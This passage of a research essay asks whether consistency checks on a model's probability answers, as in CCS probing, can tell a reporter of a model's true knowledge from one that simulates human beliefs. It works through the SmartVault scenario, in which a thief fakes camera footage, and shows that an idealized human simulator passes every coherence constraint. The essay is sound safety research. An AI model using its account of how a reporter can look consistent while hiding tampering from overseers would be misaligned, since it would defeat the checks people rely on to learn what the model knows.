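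In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, so "liable" is the conjunction of the other two claims. The table shows each judge's opinion, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, followed by two ways of combining them.

| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
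| Judge 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they prove a general result for procedures that resemble majority voting in certain respects. In another of their examples, three employees consider a pay cut to fund a safety measure. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work, and that the loss is bearable, yet all three employees reject the pay cut because each doubts one of these premises.

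List and Pettit deal with yes-or-no judgments and set degrees of confidence aside. Averaging the judges' answers as probabilities removes the contradiction. The lower bound for "liable" is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and the average is exactly 1/3. For the employees, the three premises average 2/3 each, and the conclusion's average and lower bound are both 0 (own calculation).

For any group of coherent people, the average of their probabilities meets every constraint on unconditional probabilities, however much they disagree. Each person's probabilities come from a set of weights on worlds that adds up to 1. Averaging those weights gives another set that also adds up to 1, and it produces the averaged probabilities (own derivation).

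Which of these group opinions a reporter copies depends on how it is trained on the labels. If many people answer each question yes or no, and training minimizes the squared difference between the reporter's answer and theirs, the best answer is the average, which is the share who said yes. If training minimizes the absolute difference instead, the best answer is the majority's (own derivation). Two human-belief reporters trained on the same labels, one with each method, could therefore get penalties of 0 and 1 on the court case. The favourable result for averaging also requires the same people, or random samples of them, to answer all the questions.

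Conditional questions are an exception. Suppose one person gives A 0.9 and "B given A" 0.9, and so gives "A and B" 0.81. Another gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. Both people are coherent, but their answers average 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41, and the rule for conditional probability requires the conjunction to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference of 0.16 adds a penalty of about 0.026 (own calculation). The coherent group answer to "B given A" would be 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, which gives more weight to the person who thinks A likely. A check with conditional questions could therefore detect a reporter that averages human answers question by question, even if each person's answers are coherent.

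Averaging also doesn't remove an error that most people share. In the rating version of the Linda problem, people rated "feminist bank teller" an average of 2.1 points higher than "bank teller", so a reporter of the average opinion would still break the conjunction rule.

### Errors that cancel

Some human incoherence may be shared between people, and some may be random. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested to Tversky and Kahneman that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". They considered the possibility that people hold coherent beliefs disturbed by error, but rejected it, suspecting that the incoherence went deeper.

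Costello and Watts defend something close to Lindley's view. In their model, a person estimates how often it is cloudy by going through remembered days and counting the cloudy ones, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If P is the true share of cloudy days in memory, then

average estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

The first part counts cloudy days read correctly, and the second counts other days misread as cloudy. With d = 0.25, an event with a true share of 0.1 gets an average estimate of 0.3, and one with a true share of 0.9 gets 0.7. Random misreading therefore pulls estimates systematically towards 0.5.

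Whether this pull breaks a constraint depends on how many probabilities are on each side of the equation. The rule that combines "and" with "or", p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B), has two on each side, so the noise adds the same amount to both and the rule still holds on average. Additivity has one probability on the left and two on the right, so the right side should be too large by d. Splitting "A or B" into its three exclusive parts should give an error of 2d. Negation symmetry still holds on average because a sentence loses what its negation gains.

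In the experiment with twelve pairs of weather conditions, the average error on the "and" with "or" rule was 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy about half the time. Costello and Watts then asked 68 students about nine pairs, adding sentences such as "cold and not windy", and analysed the answers of 66. The table gives three results from this experiment, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are this report's calculations from the published averages and standard deviations.

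| Constraint | Predicted average error | Observed average error | Penalty from the average error alone | Average penalty of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" with "or" | 0 | −0.039 | 0.0015 | 0.078 |
| Additivity | d | 0.265 | 0.070 | 0.148 |
| "A or B" in three parts | 2d | 0.487 | 0.238 | 0.416 |

A reporter that had only the average error would incur a penalty about 46 times as large under additivity as under the "and" with "or" rule. Averages for particular pairs of conditions may depart further from the rules, so the penalty for averaged opinion could be higher. For individuals, the difference between the two rules is much smaller, because a squared penalty doesn't let one person's positive error cancel another's negative one. Either rule would detect a reporter that imitated individual answers, including their random variation.

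The cancellation is close but perhaps not exact. The average error of −0.039 is about 3.4 standard errors from zero if one treats the 594 answers as independent (own calculation). This overstates the precision, because each student gave nine of the answers. Costello and Watts also report an average of almost exactly zero, but they get it by pooling this result with an error of +0.038 on another identity.

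The averages don't prove that misreading is the cause either, since anything that pulls every estimate towards 0.5 by the same proportion would produce them. But students whose answers implied a higher d committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57, which gives some further support for noise.

The model fits the Linda results less well. It predicts that the average estimate for a conjunction never exceeds the average for either part, and that a person commits the fallacy at most half the time. Costello and Watts argue that confounding factors inflated the observed rates, which exceed 80%, and note that the limit of one half depends on assuming equal noise for simple and compound events. But the rating study also found a large gap between the averages, which this kind of noise does not explain. People's answers are probably noisy in general and also contain shared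 errors on questions where a detail makes a story more convincing. The most useful checks for catching averaged human opinion would then be additivity, to detect the noise, and conjunctions like Linda's, to detect the shared errors.

### Deceived but consistent

These are all errors of reasoning, but in the SmartVault case the person reasons correctly and is wrong because they don't know that a thief has faked the picture.

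Suppose the person watching the screen assigns a probability of 0.95 to "the diamond is in the vault", 0.97 to "the camera is working" and 0.94 to both being true. The probability of the conjunction is below that of either part and above the lower bound of 0.92, so the penalty is zero. A truthful reporter that reads the predictor's knowledge of the theft might give 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, and its penalty would also be zero (own example). The constraints therefore can't be used to determine which set of answers fits the vault. As Tversky and Kahneman note, outside random sampling, probability theory restricts how probabilities relate to each other but does not determine their values.

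The penalties can still be useful because a search chooses one reporter for all questions. If a reporter copies human reasoning everywhere, it may incur penalties for its mistakes about Linda or the weather, and the search may reject it before anyone asks about the vault. But the search would be rejecting it for its faulty reasoning, and a reporter with the same ignorance but better reasoning would avoid those penalties. The next question is whether one can build such a reporter by repairing incoherent opinions.

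People could also make reasoning errors on questions about tampering, because tampering makes a good story. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. People might similarly find "a thief replayed old footage and took the diamond" more probable than "someone took the diamond", especially if they see the two statements separately.

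A squared penalty is tiny for an error between such small probabilities. The forecasters rated the conjunction more than three times as probable as one of its parts, but the penalty is only (0.0047 − 0.0014)², or about 0.00001. The betting-market score is better suited to small probabilities and gives about 0.001, which is still a tenth of the level that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure (own calculation). If people consider tampering very unlikely, a check needs either many such questions or a stricter score to detect their mistakes about it.

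### What a truthful reporter pays

A truthful reporter copies whatever incoherence the model's own beliefs contain. Checking coherence is hard even for a computer, which limits how coherent any model can be. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, study the problem, proposed by Nils Nilsson, of deciding whether the probabilities assigned to several clauses are coherent. A clause is a sentence that joins simple sentences or their negations with "or".

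Testing for coherence is hard even in the special case where every clause has a probability of 1. The probabilities are then coherent exactly when some world makes all the clauses true at once (own derivation). Finding out whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of it quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A fast general test for coherence would also solve satisfiability quickly, so there is probably no such test either.

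A model's beliefs can still be coherent. If the simple sentences are logically independent, a model can label each one true or false and work out every compound from those answers. This takes little computation and makes the model coherent, though very often wrong. Coherence is harder when a model is unsure. If it gives some probability to every world, it must give 0 to every contradiction and more than 0 to everything else, so it has to recognize contradictions of any length, which is the satisfiability problem again (own derivation). A model with limited computing power will therefore make some mistakes on long compounds. This gives much less reason to expect mistakes on conjunctions of two sentences, which most of the checks use. We would have to measure whether language models make those mistakes anyway.

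The probe can also introduce incoherence. Suppose the model's beliefs are perfectly coherent, but the probe pulls its answers towards 0.5 in the way that Costello and Watts describe for human memory, with d = 0.05. Additivity is then off by 0.05, which gives a penalty of 0.0025. A reporter of average human answers with d = 0.25 would have a penalty of 0.0625. Since both penalties are above zero, only the difference of 0.06 helps distinguish the two reporters. If the probe for the truth had d = 0.3, its penalty would be 0.09, and the search would select the human-belief reporter (own calculation). The "and" with "or" rule would not distinguish them in either case, because the errors cancel.

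No fixed level of penalty can therefore show whether a reporter is giving human beliefs or the truth. Researchers would need to know the penalty each kind of reporter would incur on the same questions. They can estimate the penalty for human beliefs by asking people. The penalty for a truthful reporter is harder to find, because measuring it directly requires having one. They could train a probe on questions with known answers and measure its coherence, but a human-belief reporter matches the labels on such questions just as well, so the probe might be reporting human beliefs instead.

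## Building a coherent human simulator that passes

Farquhar and colleagues predict that agents' beliefs will be naturally consistent. This prediction is often wrong for real people, but it holds exactly for an idealized person who has the same evidence as the people watching the screen and makes no errors of logic or probability. An idealized human simulator is a reporter that gives this person's answers.

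### The no-penalty argument

The case that no coherence constraint can catch this simulator has three premises:

1. Any probabilities that come from a single set of weights on worlds satisfy every coherence constraint.
2. The idealized person's beliefs come from such a set of weights.
3. The simulator reports those beliefs exactly.

It follows that the simulator's penalty is zero on every coherence constraint.

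The first premise is true by definition, because a coherence constraint follows from logic or the probability axioms alone. Any check that some set of weights on worlds fails relies on a further assumption, as the rule that multiplies p(A) by p(B) relies on independence. The second premise defines reasoning without error, which doesn't require the weights to be accurate. The third covers language as well as belief. A constraint that treats "or" as inclusive will penalize a simulator that treats it as exclusive, however well the person reasons.

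The number of constraints makes no difference, because the no-penalty argument also covers checks that nobody has written yet. This is a stronger claim than saying the simulator scores well on the checks researchers have tried. A fifty-first check might still expose a reporter that had low penalties on the first fifty.

It also covers other ways of scoring. Paleka and colleagues' betting-market penalty is the profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the answers. A trader who profits in every world has a positive expected profit whatever weights we give the worlds. But under the idealized person's own weights, no bet at her prices has a positive expected profit, so the guaranteed profit is zero (own derivation).

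A truthful reporter has no such guarantee. If the model's beliefs or the probe's answers are even slightly incoherent, a perfect simulator of an idealized human will score higher on coherence than the truthful reporter. Adding more constraints could then favor the simulator.

The argument shows only that such a reporter is possible, not that a language model contains one or that a search would find it. But for a small case, such a reporter is easy to write down in at least two ways.

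### Conditioning on the footage

One way to build a coherent human simulator is to start with coherent beliefs and update them on what the person sees. Suppose the person watching the vault considers three worlds possible. Before seeing the footage, she gives them the weights in the second column of the table (own example).

| World | Her weight before | Does the footage show a diamond? | Her weight after seeing a diamond | Informed model's weight |
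|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, feed faithful | 0.90 | Yes | 0.989 | about 0 |
| Diamond stolen, feed faked | 0.01 | Yes | 0.011 | about 1 |
| Diamond stolen, feed shows the theft | 0.09 | No | 0 | 0 |

When the footage shows a diamond, she rules out the third world. The other two have a total weight of 0.91, so she divides each by 0.91 to make them add up to 1 again. The first becomes 0.90 / 0.91 = 0.989.

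She therefore gives a probability of 0.989 to "the diamond is present", to "the feed is faithful", and to their conjunction. The conjunction's probability does not exceed that of either part and is above its lower bound of 0.978. Additivity holds because she gives no weight to a world where the diamond is present and the feed is faked. A model that has inferred the thief's plan gives about 0 to all three sentences, and its answers are coherent for the same reason. The CCS confidence term barely separates the simulator from this model, since it adds only 0.011², or about 0.0001, to the simulator's loss on each sentence.

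Her starting weights could be different. A more suspicious person might start with 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, and would end at 0.495 for all three sentences. Her answers are less wrong and just as coherent, but she is no better informed about this particular theft. Every choice of starting weights gives a different idealized human, and all of them pass.

Christiano and colleagues wrote code for a reporter of this kind in a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor models individual cells. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The simulated human starts with weights on possible histories of these objects, sets the weight of every history that conflicts with the observed counts to zero, and rescales the rest. To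 answer whether an object is at a given place and time, the simulated human adds up the weights of the histories in which the object is there.

The truthful reporter in their example translates the object into a pattern of cells, then adds up the predictor's weights on the cell histories that contain this pattern. Since both reporters answer by adding up weights on complete histories, neither can violate a coherence constraint (own derivation).

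The code includes one more step, which would fail if done carelessly. The predictor may assign probability to more than one possible set of observations, so the simulator computes the human's answer for each set and averages these answers using the predictor's probabilities. Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to footage with a diamond and footage with an empty pedestal. Averaging the human's weights then gives 0.4945 to the first world in the table, 0.0055 to the second and 0.5 to the third. These weights add up to 1, so the simulator can use them to answer any question coherently.

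Suppose someone asks, "Given that the diamond was stolen, is the feed faked?" The averaged weights give 0.0055 / 0.5055, or about 0.011. But a simulator that averages the human's answers gets 0.5, because she answers 1 if she sees a diamond and 0 if she sees an empty pedestal. Multiplying 0.5 by the 0.5055 for "stolen" gives 0.253 for "stolen and faked" instead of 0.0055, and the penalty is about 0.061 (own calculation). To pass, the simulator has to average the weights first and calculate conditional answers from the result.

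### Repairing incoherent opinions

The other construction starts from opinions people hold and moves them to the nearest coherent ones. For example, someone might assign probability 0.2 to "Linda is a bank teller" and 0.4 to "Linda is a feminist bank teller." This is incoherent because the second statement can't be more probable than the first. The nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.3 and 0.3.

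This repair also makes the answers more accurate, whatever the truth about Linda is. Score each answer by its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false, and add the two scores (own calculation):

| What is true of Linda | Error of 0.2 and 0.4 | Error of 0.3 and 0.3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist bank teller | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Bank teller, not a feminist | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
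| Not a bank teller | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The reason this always works is geometric. Each pair of answers is a point on a graph, with the probability of "bank teller" on the horizontal axis and that of "feminist bank teller" on the vertical axis. The three possible truths are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent answers fill the triangle between them. The person's answers lie outside it. A line from her point to the nearest point of the triangle meets the edge at a right angle, with the whole triangle on the far side, so moving her answers along this line brings them closer to all three corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each corner falls by at least the square of the distance moved, and that square is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

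The statistician Bruno de Finetti studied this connection between coherence and accuracy for squared error, and later writers, including Dennis Lindley in 1982 and James Joyce in 1998, extended or analysed his work. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score only by reporting their real probabilities. Squared error is proper. For example, if your real probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.24, while reporting 0.65 gives 0.2425. Absolute error isn't proper, because reporting 0.65 lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47.

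Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower total error in every possible world. They also proved that if a set of answers is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every world. Their total error is the sum of a separate score for each sentence, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that are not sums of this kind. Philosophers use these results to argue that people's degrees of belief ought to be coherent.

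Even strong pressure towards coherence may not make a human-belief reporter truthful, though it might bring the reporter closer to the truth. The search repairs an incoherence with the smallest change that removes it, and that change may have little to do with the facts of the case.

Suppose the person at the screen assigns probability 0.90 to "the diamond is in the vault" and 0.96 to "the diamond is in the vault and the camera is working". The nearest coherent answers are 0.93 and 0.93. If a thief has taken the diamond, both sentences are false, and this correction lowers the total squared error only from 1.7316 to 1.7298. A reporter that knew about the theft could bring it close to zero. The theorem guarantees only a lower total, so individual answers can get worse. Here the probability that the diamond is in the vault, which matters most, rises from 0.90 to 0.93 (own calculation).

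The second half of the theorem explains why coherence puts no further pressure on the simulator. If the diamond is present and the feed is faithful, the simulator that gives 0.989 to all three vault sentences has a total squared error of about 0.0004, and a reporter that gives 0 to all three has an error of 3. If a thief has faked the feed, the simulator's error is about 2.93 and the other reporter's is 0 (own calculation). Neither reporter is better in every world, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the actual world.

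A search that could adjust the two answers about Linda directly would reach the same repair. The conjunction penalty is the square of the gap between the answers. The small step that reduces it fastest lowers the higher answer and raises the lower one by the same amount, so repeated steps bring both to 0.3 (own derivation). A real search changes a probe's weights, which affect many answers at once, so it may reach a different result.

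The repair can make a person certain of something they may never have believed. If both sentences about Linda have probability 0.3, "bank teller but not a feminist" has probability zero, so the repaired person is certain that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller. Later evidence can't change this by ordinary conditioning, because a probability of zero stays at zero. The repair also depends on how one measures distance. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, both probabilities become about 0.29 instead of 0.3 (own calculation). The same person can therefore have more than one coherent version, and every version passes the check.

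Conditioning produces a more natural idealized human because it starts from a view of how the world works. Repair is a more convincing picture of what a penalty might do to a reporter that starts by copying people. Both methods improve the reporter's reasoning without giving it any more information about the theft.

### Where better reasoning is enough

On some subjects, better reasoning does lead to the truth. Coherence fixes the probability of every tautology and contradiction, so questions of pure logic have only one coherent set of answers. The same applies to anything that follows from premises everyone agrees on.

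Many people would have to guess whether the sentence "8,051 is a prime number" is true, and might well say it is. But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the rules of arithmetic entail that the sentence is false. Anyone who is fully coherent and gives those rules probability 1 must give the sentence probability 0 (own example). A reporter that copied ordinary people would fail to do this, and a check could catch it by asking separately about the factors and about primality. The exception covers every mathematical sentence that accepted axioms prove or refute, but not those they leave undecided.

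Someone has to write down the right constraints, but nobody needs to know the final answer in advance, because a proof breaks into small steps. If A entails B and B entails C, each step has its own constraint, and a reporter that gives A probability 1 must also give probability 1 to B and therefore to C. Once another person or a machine has supplied the proof, someone who can check each step can write these constraints, even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

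On such questions the idealized human is always right, so a truthful reporter and the idealized simulator can disagree only when the model is wrong. If the model represents 8,051 as prime, a truthful reporter repeats the mistake and the idealized simulator doesn't. A high score on a mathematical test is therefore poor evidence that a reporter reports the model's beliefs, even if it is good evidence that the reporter isn't copying ordinary human errors.

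Better reasoning can also expose some thefts. Suppose everyone agrees on how light travels and when the sun rose, and the fake footage contains a shadow at a slightly wrong angle. A person glancing at the screen would miss this, but the idealized person would work out that the picture can't be from this morning and report the tampering. The simulator gives a wrong answer only when the footage and the actions, combined with everything people know, contain no such contradiction. A competent thief would try to avoid leaving one, and so would a system that searches for plans people will approve.

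### Anchoring a few known facts

Because premises matter so much, researchers might try to supply some as anchors, which are sentences whose answers they fix because they already know them. An anchor is a label rather than a coherence constraint, but coherence carries its effect to other sentences.

If a sentence with probability 1 entails another, the other also gets probability 1, and so on down the chain. When the premises are uncertain, this constraint weakens. The probability of a conclusion that follows from several premises is at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With ten premises at 0.95, the conclusion must get at least 0.5. With twenty, the lower bound is 0, so the anchors no longer restrict the answer (own calculation).

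Anchors don't constrain sentences that are logically independent of them. Anchoring three of ten independent sentences reduces the 1,024 possible worlds to 128, and the other seven can still be true or false in any combination.

In the vault, an obvious anchor is "the footage shows a diamond", since anyone can see that it does. This rules out the third world in the table. If w is the weight on the first world, then "the diamond is present", "the feed is faithful" and their conjunction all have probability w. Coherence now requires the three answers to be equal, but it allows any w from 0 to 1. The simulator's w is 0.989, and the truthful reporter's is about 0.

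Suppose someone then opens the vault and finds it empty. Fixing "the diamond is present" at 0 makes w zero, so this one label also implies that the feed is fake. But an empty vault doesn't determine who took the diamond, whether a guard helped, or what will happen tomorrow night. A simulator can answer those questions the way a person would if they knew the vault was empty but otherwise had only human evidence (own example).

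Researchers would have a stronger test if they could open the vault in many such scenes and label what they found. A reporter that uses only the footage and the actions could not match the labels, at least when scenes with the same footage and actions had different outcomes. The test would then rely mainly on the labels, with coherence reducing how many the researchers need. But nobody can reliably check the outcome in the cases that motivate the problem.

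Christiano and colleagues mention a related hope in a footnote. If researchers could build a narrow reporter that answers just one question correctly, they could require a general reporter to agree with it. For example, if the narrow reporter could be trusted to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in every scene, the general reporter would have to give the same answer, and coherence would require its other answers to agree with whatever that answer entails. Building the narrow reporter still requires solving the original problem for at least one question.

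They also consider identifying a concept from a few facts about it. Suppose the predictor reasons about quarks, the particles inside atomic nuclei, and nobody knows which arrangement of quarks is a diamond. One might specify only that diamonds are rare, occur in the earth's mantle, and are hard and sparkly, then look for a translation that fits. If the translation also predicted the other things people know about diamonds, that would be evidence that it was right.

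But a simulated human believes all these things about diamonds too. Christiano and colleagues accept that the search would return the human simulator unless they specify the possible translations in a way that rules it out, and they are not sure that any suitable restriction exists. More generally, the simulator already matches any anchor that the people at the screen believe, so an anchor can count against it only if the researchers know something that the simulated person doesn't.

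Coherence spreads wrong anchors to new questions just as well as correct ones. If a labeller mistakenly fixes "the feed is faithful" at 1, and the footage shows a diamond, coherence forces "the diamond is present" to 1. A reporter that accepts both anchors but truthfully answers 0 to that question incurs the largest possible penalty, 1² = 1. If it rejects the mistaken anchor, it is penalised for that instead.

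### Whether this is still human belief

Calling such a reporter human may seem unfair. A perfectly coherent person would know every theorem that follows from the axioms she accepts. She would often know the contents of an encrypted message, because the text can be calculated if only one readable version fits. Christiano and colleagues use encryption as an example of an inference that no practical system could carry out. No human has ever had such beliefs, so a reporter that gives them isn't predicting what any actual person would say.

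After the copy of the watcher and the more thorough human-style reasoner, Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter whose concepts include everything that people could learn with help from AI systems. The last reporter in the series uses the best model of the world a human could understand, and they still call it a human simulator for convenience.

The reporter's name matters less than its source of information. By this report's definition, an idealized human simulator has only the evidence a human has, and coherence removes only the errors in how the person uses that evidence. The simulator will still answer 0.989 when the model has calculated that the diamond is gone. A search for the model's knowledge that returned this reporter would have failed.

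Still, the idealization leaves fewer and stranger cases to worry about. The simulator of an ordinary observer is wrong about every trick that fools her, while the idealized simulator is wrong only about tricks that she couldn't have worked out even with unlimited time. One of Christiano and colleagues' examples is an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through an effect in its transistors, based on physics that no human understands. A person without the relevant concepts can't put a sensible weight on that possibility, however carefully she reasons, because coherence only constrains how she divides her weight among the worlds she has thought of.

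### Russell's novelist

Philosophers debated whether coherence is enough for truth long before language models existed. According to the coherence theory of truth, a statement is true because it fits into the right system of beliefs, not because it matches something outside them. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912, Standard Ebooks online edition), Bertrand Russell objects that there is no reason to think only one coherent system exists. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened.

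The thief's footage is a coherent fiction of this kind. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers call another version of the objection the "Bishop Stubbs objection", after an example in Russell's *Philosophical Essays*. The bishop died peacefully, but "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" fits with some other set of claims, including false ones about a trial and an execution.

According to Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*, the idealist philosopher Harold Joachim held that anything less than the whole truth eventually contradicts itself, so no false system can be fully coherent. If Joachim were right, a coherence check would work, because researchers could keep asking questions until the human-belief reporter contradicted itself. Russell replied that nobody had shown that a consistent whole could not contain false statements, and he found Leibniz's idea of many possible worlds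 more in keeping with modern logic. The vault example supports Russell. Each of its three worlds is consistent on its own, so logic alone can't rule any of them out.

Christiano and colleagues suspect, for a similar reason, that a bad reporter can always find a way to look consistent. If it couldn't, consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. But they point out that people also use other standards to choose between consistent stories, such as preferring simple models that have worked before.

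Coherence theorists can make a more modest reply by dropping the claim that only one coherent system exists. They can say that a true statement has to fit with one specified set of beliefs, and that stories about hanged bishops fit with the wrong set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives several candidates for this set: the largest consistent set of things that people now believe, what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe.

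This reply replaces the problem of choosing a reporter with the problem of choosing the specified set. If the set is what people now believe, the human-belief reporter is correct by definition. If it is what an omniscient being believes, one would need to know the truth to run the check. What people would believe at the limit of inquiry comes closest to what one would want, since somebody might have discovered the theft by then. But those beliefs depend on evidence that the person at the screen doesn't have and that logic can't provide.

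Coherence theorists may also have a historical complaint, since Candlish and Damnjanovic argue in *The Coherence Theory of Truth* that the theory was Russell's invention. They also believe that none of the philosophers usually associated with it held it, though they don't try to show that in the paper. Even if they are right, the objection still applies to anyone who hopes to find the truth by searching for consistent answers, because that hope depends on there being only one consistent system.

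Defenders of coherence sometimes appeal to cases where coherence seems to be all we have to go on. *Coherence Theory of Truth*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of the Battle of Hastings. We can check "there is a cat on the mat" by looking, but we can compare the claim that the battle took place in 1066 only with documents and other claims. The person watching the vault is closer to the historian's position than she realizes, because she has only a picture of the diamond and her reasons for trusting it.

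Coherentism about justification is a more cautious view, which concerns whether a person has good reasons for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* emphasizes that it isn't a theory of truth. It still faces a version of Russell's objection. Any coherent system of beliefs is contradicted by other systems that are equally coherent, so coherence alone can't justify choosing one. A common reply is that the system has to include the beliefs people get from their senses, which a novelist's invention lacks.

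This reply is more persuasive, and a coherentist can accept the vault case without difficulty. The person at the screen has looked, has reasoned well, and is justified in believing that the diamond is there, and justified beliefs can be false. But she has observed only the footage, which the thief arranged for her to see.

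## Judging whether a search would find the coherent simulator

An idealized human simulator incurs no penalty, but neither do many other reporters, and a search returns only one of them. The result depends partly on what the reporter can compute. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already calculated, so it can find a coherent simulator only if the model more or less represents one. A trained reporter with its own layers can do further computation, so it could build a simulator that the model never represented, if training favours that.

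### A short list of candidates

In December 2022, Burns explained why he thought a search like CCS could help find the beliefs of a future language model, even one that knew far more than people do. His argument concerns "truth-like" features, which have the same logical consistency as truth, and it rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them with something like CCS.
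3. One of them records what the model itself takes to be true.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

The first hypothesis concerns what helps a model predict text. On a random question, working out whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so may help, but working out whether Bill Gates in particular would think so rarely would, unless the text mentions him. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits of information would then be missing, enough to choose among two to eight features. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 features, would probably not be very different.

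For the third hypothesis, Burns imagined a prompt containing very hard questions with correct answers that the model knows and no human does. A good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too, and to predict it, the model has to keep track of what is true. Burns gave a roughly 75–80% chance that future models would represent truth in this way or that researchers could easily get them to, with most of that confidence coming from the second possibility. He guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say is true. If so, experiments on those models could not show whether a search would find the model's own beliefs rather than human beliefs, because the models represented only the human ones.

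For the second hypothesis, he suggested finding one feature, then looking for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first. This would be a problem for the two features that matter most here, the model's beliefs and human beliefs, because they may be highly correlated. If they agree on 95% of questions, and half the answers in each set are yes, their correlation is 0.9 (own calculation). A search that found human beliefs first and required the second feature to be uncorrelated would then reject the model's beliefs. The search would have to allow high correlations or use questions on which the two often disagree, and those questions are hard to collect without knowing what the model believes.

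Burns suggested a few ways to choose among the remaining candidates, such as using questions that people cannot answer. These help only if the list of candidates really is short and includes the model's own belief.

### Imitations of the truth

Christiano replied that he mostly agreed. He did not think other truth-like features would be a big problem if the model represents truth very simply, such as along a single direction in its activations. A reporter whose answers are "calculated to look like the truth" would be much more complicated than a linear probe, so a search restricted to simple probes would not find it. He thought stricter consistency checks would easily rule out anything less elaborate.

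No coherence check rules out the idealized human simulator, so Christiano's argument has to exclude it for being complicated. It is complicated if the probe has to compute what an idealized human would believe. But if the model has already computed this and stored the result along one direction, reading the result is as simple as reading the truth.

There is no obvious reason for a language model to represent an idealized, coherent version of human beliefs. It is trained to predict what people write, and people commit the conjunction fallacy and misjudge the weather. A model that represented their beliefs without these errors would predict their writing less well. Burns's first hypothesis is therefore more plausible for the idealized simulator than for human belief in general. Strict constraints would also penalize the ordinary human errors that a model has reason to represent.

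However, people with firm opinions on logically independent questions can be coherent without any idealizing, and a model may well represent those opinions. A probe could also correct some human errors with a simple adjustment. If the model has one feature for human belief and another for whether a sentence contains "and", a probe could combine them to lower its answers on conjunctions. For someone who assigns 0.2 to "bank teller" and 0.4 to "feminist bank teller", the probe might then output 0.2 for both, which is coherent (own example).

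Christiano was less sure than Burns that truth would stay easy to read. He saw less reason for a model to represent claims made in human language very simply when it understands things that humans don't. He still gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would be simpler than calculating whatever answer gets the lowest loss, at least until some time after models pass human level.

### Whose beliefs a model represents

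Farquhar and colleagues reject the first hypothesis. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. A model also has room for these beliefs, because it can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. They expect that richer constraints would not rule out these belief features.

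The candidates need not be human either. In an informal account of the work, the team pointed out that a very capable model might represent another very capable agent, or a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the question being asked. Imagining what would follow if one were wrong is an ordinary way to reason, so this is less contrived than it sounds. Tests that exploit human ignorance would miss such a copy, because it would know everything the model knows about the camera and still be wrong about the diamond.

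Part of this disagreement is about what "represents" means. Burns counted features that a model computes on nearly every question, while Farquhar and colleagues list features that a model could compute when the text makes them relevant. A search over a fixed set of questions can only find features that are active on those questions. If the text never brings up a political group, the search may not find that group's beliefs. But the team also suspected that the model's own knowledge might appear only under some prompts, so a short list of features could omit the one researchers want.

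### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what a search finds when the text contains a distraction. They used three models: T5 (which Burns and colleagues had also tested), a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. They compared CCS with two searches that ignore negation. One is Burns and colleagues' cruder method, and the other sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

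The first experiment used film reviews, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three searches had classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to chance, 50%. The two simpler searches sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

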